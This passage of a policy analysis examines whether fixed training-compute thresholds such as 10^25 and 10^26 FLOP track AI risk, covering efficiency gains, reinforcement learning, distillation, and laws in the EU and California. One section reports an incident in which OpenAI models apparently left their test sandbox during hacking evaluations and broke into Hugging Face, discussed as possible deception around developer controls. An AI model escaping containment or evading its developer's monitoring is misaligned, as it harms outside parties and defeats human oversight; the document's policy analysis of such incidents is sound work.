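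The gain varies a lot by task. Models showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks, and they barely got better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. They improved most at mathematics and programming, probably because answers in those fields are easy to check. Most benchmarks use questions with checkable answers, so an average over benchmarks may overstate the gain on ordinary work. The estimates come from only a few model pairs, too few to show how the gain changes with compute.

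### How far the returns continue

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring how success rates rise during reinforcement learning. They fitted this curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R0 is the share at the start, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. In one fit, B was about 2, which means the model has made 90% of its possible gain at three times Cmid and 99% at ten times Cmid. Returns therefore run out fairly quickly for a given model and set of training problems. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted its results at 100,000.

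Better methods can raise the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%, although the change made little difference to this model once they had added their other improvements. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but gave better final results. The compute-equivalent gain of a method with a higher ceiling grows without limit as the older method nears its ceiling, so a small test can badly undervalue the newer method.

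Reinforcement learning also makes better use of compute when it starts from a stronger model. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Below its ceiling, the success rate rose by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and by more for models with more pre-training data. According to their fitted formula, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters to 28% for one of 680 million. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematical text, also learned faster from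 reinforcement learning after more pre-training.

Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes a similar link in a commercial coding model, where a lower pre-training loss led to better results after reinforcement learning. However, the advantage of a larger model may level off. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. Larger models learned more from the same compute, but this advantage tailed off above 32 billion parameters. This is compatible with the chess results, in which the amount of pre-training data mattered more than model size. The mathematics training also improved the models very little in code or science.

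In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord is more pessimistic about the returns. OpenAI's charts for o1 show that using 100 times more compute per answer raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a developer would need 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more compute per answer.

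The early increases in reinforcement learning compute added little to the total because they started from around 1% of pre-training compute. The table shows how another tenfold increase changes the total when pre-training compute stays the same.

| Reinforcement learning before the increase, relative to pre-training | Total training compute grows by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
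| 100% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 9.2 |

Ord estimates that each of these increases improves the model about as much as letting it think for three times as long. A chart from xAI suggests that its Grok 4 model had already reached the third row in July 2025. Relative to total training compute, the gain from reinforcement learning therefore shrinks as its share of that compute grows, unless the developer also does more pre-training.

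Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord's figures come from a few points on charts with unlabelled compute axes, and that better methods have probably steepened the curve since. Performance with Khatri and colleagues' best recipe improves more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as with an older one. If OpenAI's curve had become twice as steep, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking would take about 100 times more reinforcement learning instead of 10,000.

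Short runs make it hard to tell how close the ceiling is. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two fits were often almost identical. When the researchers extended training to nearly twice the compute, the results for a version trained on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, while those for a version trained on mathematics and code began to flatten.

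They also compared the trained models with the original ones when each had up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics, the trained models usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. So for some skills, such as mathematics, the gain disappears if the user can make many attempts and recognise a right answer.

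The move towards reinforcement learning can reduce the total compute a developer uses to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI used a smaller model and concentrated on the later stages of training.

### Learning from a stronger model

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns only which token came next in the text. In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, gives a probability for every possible next token, and a smaller model, the student, learns to match these probabilities. If the next word is "sofa", the student might also learn that "couch" was nearly as likely. Developers can also train the student on text that the teacher has written, such as worked solutions to problems.

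The compute behind a distilled model goes into training the teacher, running it on the student's training text, and training the student. For example, a teacher with 100 billion active parameters might be trained on 20 trillion tokens, and a student with 8 billion parameters on 5 trillion.

| Stage | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^25 |
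| Running the teacher | 2 × 10^11 × (5 × 10^12) | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Training the student | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) | 2.4 × 10^23 |

The EU's guidelines let the student's provider leave out the teacher's training, so the student's total would be about 1.2 × 10^24 if the compute used to run the teacher counts. That training still counts towards the teacher's own total.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute distillation saves, using students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. For a student of a given size, distillation was more efficient than ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute. Beyond that, ordinary training did at least as well. The gain is therefore transient, although it lasts longer for larger students. When the researchers included the teacher's training in the budget, ordinary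 training always gave a lower loss, so distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses.

The teacher's quality limits what a student can learn by imitation, but the limit is not strict. In the formula fitted by Busbridge and colleagues, the student's loss equals the teacher's loss plus an amount that shrinks toward zero as the student gets larger and is trained on more text. Some students in the experiments nevertheless achieved a lower loss than their teachers. A better teacher can also produce a worse student, because a small model may be unable to imitate a much more capable one.

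A student model can also improve after distillation. Xiaomi distilled its models into one with 9 billion parameters, then improved it with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has passed capability back and forth between models. Ho and Berg note that DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from a version of the reasoning model R1 that was built on the older V2.5. DeepSeek then used V3 as the base for the released R1. This makes it hard to say which training run produced a given skill.

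Benchmarks may overstate how much a distilled model has learned. Epoch AI warns that such models tend to do unusually well on benchmarks and seem more brittle in other uses.

### Longer thinking

A finished model can do better on a hard question by reasoning for longer, checking its work or starting again. By the rule of two operations per active parameter per token, Xiaomi's larger model uses about 8.4 × 10^16 operations to write a million tokens. That is tiny compared with the compute used in a training run, but every use requires more. Training thresholds exclude this compute, although they count the same kind of generation during reinforcement learning. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences for governance depend on whether developers use the growing amount of compute for deployment or for training.

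Gains from longer thinking usually diminish. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems, which let a model work through a task in many steps, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated their solutions in Elo points, the chess scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Simply repeating a task adds 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because someone with ten times as many independent attempts as another person is ten times as likely to have the best one. Several agents improved faster than this at first because they could build on their earlier work. With larger budgets they all fell below that rate, and starting new sessions became a better use of tokens than continuing an old one.

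It is unclear whether extra thinking helps strong base models more than weak ones. When a model makes several independent attempts at a task, the benefit depends on how hard the task is for that model. Ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success from 0.1% to about 1%, from 10% to 65%, or from 90% to almost 100%. The gain in percentage points is largest when a single attempt has an intermediate chance of success, and stronger models have an intermediate chance on harder tasks.

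Ord's comparisons suggest that newer models get more from each token of thinking. OpenAI's o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens, and GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of o3's. If those ratios hold at every budget, a tenfold increase in thinking helps the older and newer models equally. These models differ in reinforcement learning and perhaps in pre-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger base model. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning also lets a model do some tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of thinking.

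The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance also falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score in December. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly through distillation. A developer can therefore pay for longer thinking to get an ability before later models provide it cheaply.

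### Teams of agents

Several agents can also divide a task and exchange messages, but the messages use tokens that the agents could have spent on reasoning. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for what is left:

tokens per call = (B − S) / (K × T)

B is the total token budget, S is the overhead (tokens used for instructions and repeated messages), K is the number of agents, and T is the number of rounds. With a budget of 10,000 tokens and an overhead of 2,000, four agents working for three rounds have 667 tokens per call. A single agent with an overhead of 500 has 9,500.

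In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), which used questions that one agent can easily work through alone, a single agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 55% correctly with a thinking budget of 1,000 tokens, compared with 51% for agents working in sequence. Raising the budget to 10,000 tokens made little difference to either score. But by one count, the single agent's thinking grew only from 535 to 1,267 tokens, so the result is little evidence of what ten times as much thinking would do.

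Teams of agents do better when the work divides into parts. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared teams with single agents, giving both the same total number of steps. Every type of team did better on a financial analysis test, by 57 to 81%, but results varied widely across the other benchmarks. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested agents that write code together with a proof that it works. When a team split the proof into smaller goals, adding compute to that team was better than running two separate teams, up to a budget of about 1,200 model calls. For agents working in sequence, two separate runs became the better choice at about 22 calls.

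How a team of AI agents is organised can matter more than how many tokens it uses. In *EvoMAS* (2026), a single agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet stalled near 29% on a set of hard reasoning questions, even with a million tokens. A system that adapted the team's structure to each task reached 44.5% with the same model. On a test of fixing software bugs, the adaptive system solved 42.7% of problems with 29 million tokens, while choosing the best of many separate attempts solved 37.8% with 40 million.

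## Whether shifting gains make FLOP thresholds mismeasure risk

Critics of compute thresholds argue that a fixed number gradually loses its connection to the risk legislators had in mind. The argument has four premises:

1. If training methods stay the same, models trained with more compute have more dangerous capabilities.
2. Efficiency gains change how much capability a given number of operations buys.
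3. What matters for a threshold is the gain at the threshold's own scale, which small experiments may misstate.
4. The mix of gains is changing, so past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones.

If all four are true, a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations corresponds to a different level of risk each year, and regulators can't easily tell how much it has changed.

### Compute and danger

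When the training method is fixed, more compute predictably lowers a model's loss, and lower loss usually improves its results on tasks. Dangerous capabilities are harder to forecast. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict which abilities will appear at which scale. A regulator can use scaling laws to estimate the loss of a run of 10^26 operations, but not to predict whether the model will be good at breaking into computer systems.

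Hooker also points to small recent models that outscore much larger older ones. The newer models had better data and fine-tuning, so these cases show that methods matter, but not that compute stops mattering when methods are equal. In the controlled pre-training experiments described earlier, more compute nearly always lowered the loss.

Risk also depends on a model's safeguards, which training compute doesn't measure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, cites DeepSeek's latest models at the time, which fell below California's threshold. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested them and found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

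The definition of a dangerous model also matters. Barnett includes models that could greatly help build a catastrophically harmful successor, and models that someone could modify to cause such harm. A model might meet that definition well before it could do serious damage by itself.

The first premise therefore holds as a general tendency. That is enough to justify using compute to decide which models to examine, but it doesn't show how dangerous a model trained with a given amount of compute is. When President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold, no publicly known model had used that much compute, so nobody could have measured how dangerous such a model would be. A threshold like this starts as a guess about risk, and any later drift is away from that guess.

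### How small tests can give the wrong answer

The second premise has strong support. Ling-mini-beta, for example, used about a seventh of the compute of a dense model to match its performance. But the size of such gains near 10^25 or 10^26 operations, which a regulator needs to know, is much less certain.

Suppose a capability took 10^26 operations with the methods in use when legislators chose a threshold. Developers have since adopted several improvements with a combined gain of 4 at every scale. They have also adopted one that fades, with a gain of 3 at 10^22 operations but only 1.2 near 10^26. At the larger scale the total gain is 4 × 1.2 = 4.8, so the capability now takes

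10^26 / 4.8 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

A researcher who measured all the gains at 10^22 would find a total of 4 × 3 = 12 and predict

10^26 / 12 ≈ 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The two answers differ by a factor of only 2.5, but they fall on opposite sides of 10^25. A regulator who trusted the small experiments would conclude that a threshold of 10^25 no longer covers the model, when the model exceeds it by a factor of two. Lowering the threshold in response would needlessly subject weaker models to regulation.

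The calculation is slightly simplified. If developers adopt the level improvements first, the fading one applies to a run that already uses only a quarter of the compute, where its gain is somewhat larger. Assuming the gain declines as a power of compute, it would be about 1.4 at that scale, and the capability would take 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is still above the threshold.

A growing gain produces the opposite mistake. If the improvement instead had a gain of 1.5 at 10^22 operations, and that gain grew by 26% with each tenfold increase in compute, it would reach about 3.8 near 10^26. This is the growth rate that Tian and colleagues' formula gives for their sparsest mixture-of-experts design in the earlier table. From the small experiments, the regulator would predict that the capability takes 1.7 × 10^25 operations, and so would expect a threshold of 10^25 to catch the model. The capability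 would actually take 6.6 × 10^24 operations, so the model would fall below the threshold.

| Gains combined | Total gain at 10^22 | Total gain near 10^26 | Compute predicted from small runs | Compute actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level and fading | 12 | 4.8 | 8.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Level and growing | 6 | 15 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| Level, fading and growing | 18 | 18 | 5.6 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^24 |

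In the last row, the two errors cancel by chance. A forecast based on small runs can therefore be right one year and go wrong later, when developers find more gains of one kind than the other.

Published comparisons don't reach the scale of the thresholds. The largest described earlier, NVIDIA's matched runs in 4 and 8 bits, used about 7 × 10^23 operations each, and California's threshold is roughly 140 times that. Companies may have made bigger comparisons privately, but outsiders have to extrapolate from smaller runs.

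### The direction of error for each technique

An efficiency gain can lead a regulator who relies on operation counts to judge a model weaker or stronger than it is, and small-scale experiments may misestimate the size of that error. The table's reference model is dense and compute-optimal, and was trained in 16 bits on lightly filtered web text.

| Change in method | How the gain changes in larger runs | A plain count makes the model look | Small runs suggest a gain that is |
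|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Grows, at least up to about 5 × 10^21 | Weaker than it is | Too small |
| Strict filtering of a fixed pool of text | Fades once the text repeats many times | Weaker than it is | Too large |
| 8-bit training | Roughly level, at about 0.8 | Slightly stronger than it is | About right |
| 4-bit training | Uncertain, but below 1 | Stronger than it is | Sometimes too large, because short runs can hide later damage |
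| Overtraining | Below 1, and level at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters | Stronger than it is | About right, if the ratio stays the same |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Unknown | Weaker than it is, mainly in mathematics and programming | Unknown |
| Distillation | Fades for a student of a given size | Weaker than it is, if the count leaves out the teacher | Too large |
| Longer thinking in use | Varies with the task | Weaker than it is, because the count excludes it | Hard to compare |

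A current model usually combines several of these changes. For example, a model might have a mixture-of-experts gain of 7, a value of 0.83 for 8-bit operations, and a gain of 3 for reasoning training without longer thinking. Moderate overtraining, to 200 tokens per parameter, multiplies the total by about 0.67, so a run of 10^25 operations would be worth about 1.2 × 10^26 operations by the reference method. If the developer overtrains as heavily as Alibaba did with Qwen3-8B, the overtraining factor is about 0.1 and the same run is worth about 1.7 × 10^25.

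These totals are rough because researchers measured the gains at different scales and on different tests, and the gains often overlap. But the sevenfold difference between the two models comes only from overtraining. Both models could appear in the same year with the same operation count, so adjusting the threshold for average progress would not change that difference.

The last row of the table is a problem for any measure taken during training, including pre-training loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed as one basis for limits on development. Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling work described earlier and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. A compute count at least includes the operations used for reinforcement learning,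 even if it undervalues them.

### How quickly a fixed number drifts

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took 10^26 operations will take fewer than 10^25 after ln(10)/ln(g) years. That time depends heavily on which estimate of g applies.

| Assumed yearly gain near the threshold | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 1.6 (half of Ho and colleagues' rate, on a logarithmic scale) | 4.6 years |
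| 2.1 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.1 years |
| 2.7 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.3 years |
| 60 (MIRI's catch-up rate) | 7 months |

The top row shows what happens if half the progress in smaller runs does not carry over to runs of 10^26 operations. Biden's order was a little over three years old in December 2026. If efficiency improved 2.7-fold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the order appeared would take about 4.6 × 10^24 by then. If only half of that progress carried over, it would take about 2.1 × 10^25. The durability of efficiency gains therefore matters for thresholds already in force, and it can determine whether the EU's threshold still covers the kind of model that the American order was meant to cover.

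The last row is there only for comparison, because MIRI's catch-up rate doesn't describe progress at the frontier.

Evidence for the fourth premise, that the mix of gains is changing, is mostly indirect. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most progress up to 2023 to two gains that grow with scale. Developers have since relied more on sparse experts, better data, distillation and reasoning training. Some of these gains appear to grow with scale and others to fade, and their balance at 10^25 FLOP is unknown.

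The conclusion doesn't depend entirely on this premise, because a fixed threshold would drift even if the mix never changed, as long as new methods had some gain at its scale. A legislature could predict the drift if the rate were steady, but a changing mix makes prediction much harder, and so would automated research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work of improving algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

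### Why the largest developers gain too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two simultaneous effects of efficiency gains. The access effect increases the number of developers who can reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect raises what each developer can achieve with its existing resources. Large developers can apply the same improvements to more compute, so they will tend to be the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones, even as older ones spread to smaller developers.

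Suppose one developer trains a model with 10^26 operations and another uses 10^24. A level gain of 4 makes their runs equivalent to 4 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^24 operations without the gain. The smaller developer can now do more, but the larger one still has 100 times as much effective compute.

If an efficiency gain changes with scale, it also changes the larger developer's lead in effective compute. The fading improvement from the worked example shrinks that lead from 100-fold to about 66-fold, while the growing one raises it to about 170-fold. Transient gains therefore help followers catch up, and durable gains preserve or widen the lead of the developer with the most compute.

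For a threshold aimed at the most advanced models, this is fairly reassuring. If every developer uses the same methods and gains equally from them, ranking models by compute still ranks them by capability. The regulator only has to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow.

A threshold aimed at a fixed danger doesn't have this advantage. If a model trained with 10^26 operations could assist with a biological attack, a later model with the same ability is still dangerous when trained with 10^25 operations, even if the leading companies have since built more capable models. By Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument, governments would have some time in this case, because a large developer will probably find the ability first and can warn others. That works only if the developer looks for the ability and shares what it finds.

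The reassurance also depends on methods spreading quickly. A company that keeps its best methods secret can match a rival using a fraction of the rival's compute, and operation counts then don't rank even frontier models correctly.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, were reportedly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and some with far fewer.

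Anthropic may still be a frontier developer under California's law because of other, larger models. But the duty to publish a transparency report wouldn't apply to models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, however capable they are. If McCandlish is right, the threshold already excludes some of the models the legislature most wanted to cover.

The statement is imprecise. "Most" is compatible with the company's strongest models being above 10^26. LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above that level, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). "Less than 10^26" could also mean either 9 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25, a large difference for a regulator deciding how far to move a threshold.

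McCandlish also gave no full accounting method. backslashN reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. It is still unclear whether the figure includes compute used to generate synthetic data, including discarded samples, or to train any teacher models. If a developer used 6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 to generate private training text, the total would be 8 × 10^25 without the generated text and 1.1 × 10^26 with it. The EU's rules require the larger figure, while California's leave the question open.

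David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, gave a much higher figure a few days earlier when he criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) describes that threshold as about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading frontier models, but gives no basis for the 10^27 figure. CSIS, using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, had counted only three models above 10^26.

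Both statements could be true, because Sacks was describing leading models across the industry and McCandlish was describing most of one company's releases. They may also have counted different things. If both figures were accurate and covered models of similar ability, Anthropic would be getting the same results as its rivals with less than a tenth of the compute. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other developers, though McCandlish acknowledged that the company can't see their data.

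McCandlish's claim deserves more weight than the other because Anthropic is describing its own training runs. The claim is also mildly against Anthropic's interest, since McCandlish said that disclosing it hurts the company competitively and that a lower threshold might cover more models from Anthropic than from most other developers. But the claim supports Anthropic's policy proposals and makes the company look unusually efficient.

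If the claim is accurate, it is evidence that a good part of recent progress survives in runs approaching 10^26 operations. If the gains had mostly faded at that scale, such models would have been very unlikely to advance the frontier against rivals with larger runs. It is still unclear which gains survived, because McCandlish credits better algorithms, a term that could cover model design, data and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has not published a matching run with older methods.

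### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 involved a different part of California's law, its incident-reporting requirement. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had left their test environment while being tested for hacking ability and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53.

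Under SB 53, "threshold" could mean either the amount of training compute that makes a model a frontier model or the event that triggers a report. The reporting duty doesn't cover models trained with less than 10^26 operations. Even if a model was trained with far more, its developer must report only if the model is involved in a "critical safety incident."

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of such an incident, which is the same in California, New York and Illinois. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to harm on the law's catastrophic scale. These three don't apply because nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited.

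The fourth category covers a frontier model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to produce it, and it must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets the first two conditions, although deception is hard to establish without knowing more about what the models did. They consider the increased risk the hardest condition to satisfy, because the incident fell far short of the mass injury or damage the law describes.

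KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the second condition more strictly, saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly and think it probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on a set task in a closed environment, not to see whether models would deceive the company and attack an outsider.

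Either way, the definition of an incident is enough to explain why OpenAI didn't have to report. The state's later comments fit this explanation, since they concern the type of event rather than the size of the model. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

According to IT之家, McCandlish instead blamed the compute threshold, saying that relying only on 10^26 operations had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. That would be true if the models involved were trained with fewer operations. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that outside analysts believed at least one OpenAI model had exceeded the threshold, but that doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or the unreleased model did. A newer model doesn't always use more compute than an older one, as with GPT-5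 and GPT-4.5, so a company can be a frontier developer while some of its newest models don't count as frontier models.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises California's November 2026 recommendations as wider incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testing throughout development. Wider reporting would address the narrow definition, and standards for every company would make the compute threshold less important, so the recommendations don't identify a single cause. The available evidence establishes that the definition alone could have excluded the incident, but leaves open whether the compute threshold would have excluded it too.

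The law's history also points to the definition. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, together with a test based on training cost. Since the compute number is the same in both bills, the difference, if Wiener is right, is in what developers must report.

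OpenAI opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's threshold is ten times lower than California's, but *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's reporting rules may still not cover the model that carried out most of the breach.

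The incident is therefore weak evidence about efficiency gains, because even a perfectly chosen compute threshold would have left it unreported if the definition of an incident excluded it. It is stronger evidence that counting compute can't substitute for a law's other provisions.

### The defence that a threshold is only a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, offer the main answer to criticisms like Hooker's. They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and they don't think it should decide which safety measures a developer must take. They would use it to identify models that deserve a closer look. Regulators can then evaluate those models' actual capabilities, though evaluations cost more and become available only later. For a first filter, low cost and availability before training can matter more than accuracy.

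This answers part of Hooker's critique. If a filter flags a heavily overtrained model that turns out to be harmless, a later evaluation can correct the mistake with modest effort. Uncertainty about which abilities will appear at a given scale is then a reason to evaluate large models rather than ignore their size.

But one of the filter's two kinds of mistake is harder to correct than the other, because a model that falls below the threshold never reaches the second stage, and nobody is obliged to find out whether it is dangerous. Mixture-of-experts designs, better data, distillation and reasoning training make this mistake more likely, because they let a capable model have a low count. Overtraining and lower precision make the count overstate capability, which a second stage can correct. Heim and Koessler's defence is therefore stronger when the count overstates capability than when it understates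 it.

The defence also describes how a threshold should work, but some laws use it differently. The EU's rules on rebuttal and designation provide a kind of second stage, although the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP only if it learns about the model in time. California has no similar rules, so no evaluation can change whether a model counts as a frontier model.

Governor Newsom raised a related concern when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted by KQED). A year later, he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

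The harm done when a threshold misses a model depends on what the law requires. Under SB 53, the public loses a transparency report and perhaps an incident report, though the company may publish the same information voluntarily. Barnett considers a much stricter rule, an international ban on training runs above a set amount of compute. Such a ban works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the limit remain safe. A single failure could be permanent, because a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and no country can easily prove that it has deleted every copy. An uncertainty of a factor of two or three, as in the worked examples, could defeat a ban, though it may be tolerable for a reporting law.

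## Ways to repair or replace a fixed threshold

The simplest way to repair a threshold that misses capable models is to lower it. A government could also update the threshold regularly, adjust each developer's compute count for better methods, or use a test other than compute. These remedies differ in how well they handle gains that change with scale and in what they require of small developers.

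### Lowering the number to 10^25

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) is a proposal written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover only developers that build models taking more than 10^25 operations to train. They must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results, hire independent evaluators and report serious incidents within 15 days.

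David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objects that a threshold of 10^25 is too low. In October 2026, he wrote that a draft bill from Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes reported that in late November he added that well-funded companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller firms and independent developers. The complaint is part of a broader charge of "regulatory capture", which Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes as using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet.

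Sacks has a point if the compute threshold is considered alone. Under the Epoch AI assumptions used earlier for Xiaomi's budget, pre-training with 10^25 operations would cost roughly $12 million to $56 million in chip time, which many startups could raise. But the size test exempts most of them. A startup with $100 million in revenue and a $400 million research budget could train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and have no obligations under the proposal. In one respect, Anthropic's plan imposes less on small firms than California's current law, which places basic duties on any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue.

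The word "eventually" is harder to answer. As 10^25 operations become cheaper, more companies will meet the compute test, and which companies are covered will depend almost entirely on the size test. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's work with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting the revenue threshold. WIRED replied that a handful of promising startups arguably could, since a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. But a company that spends over $1 billion a year on research can presumably afford an outside evaluator, so Sacks's concern about fixed costs applies to it much less.

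陈 (2026), in an analysis of the bill titled *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, estimates that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI meet both conditions today. The list includes no Chinese companies, so the number could be higher if the law applied to foreign developers, but most Silicon Valley companies would still not meet the conditions.

This defence covers the bill only if the bill keeps the size test. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The wording may also change. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc,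 2026). The advocates mainly complained that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would find it too hard to block a dangerous model, and they did not object to the compute number.

Cutting a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 offsets a total tenfold efficiency gain at that scale, whatever mix of level, growing and fading gains produced it. Progress at the rates considered earlier, from 1.6-fold to 2.7-fold a year, would use up that margin in two to five years. The lower threshold also covers more models that are heavily overtrained, which are weaker than compute-optimal models trained with the same compute. Anthropic doesn't present 10^25 as permanent. The framework says that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a capability-based threshold may then make sense.

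A lower threshold may also encourage developers to train with less compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that startups, universities and Chinese companies under export controls already have good reasons to train efficiently. A threshold gives large companies a reason too, if efficient training keeps their models below it.

### Revising the number regularly

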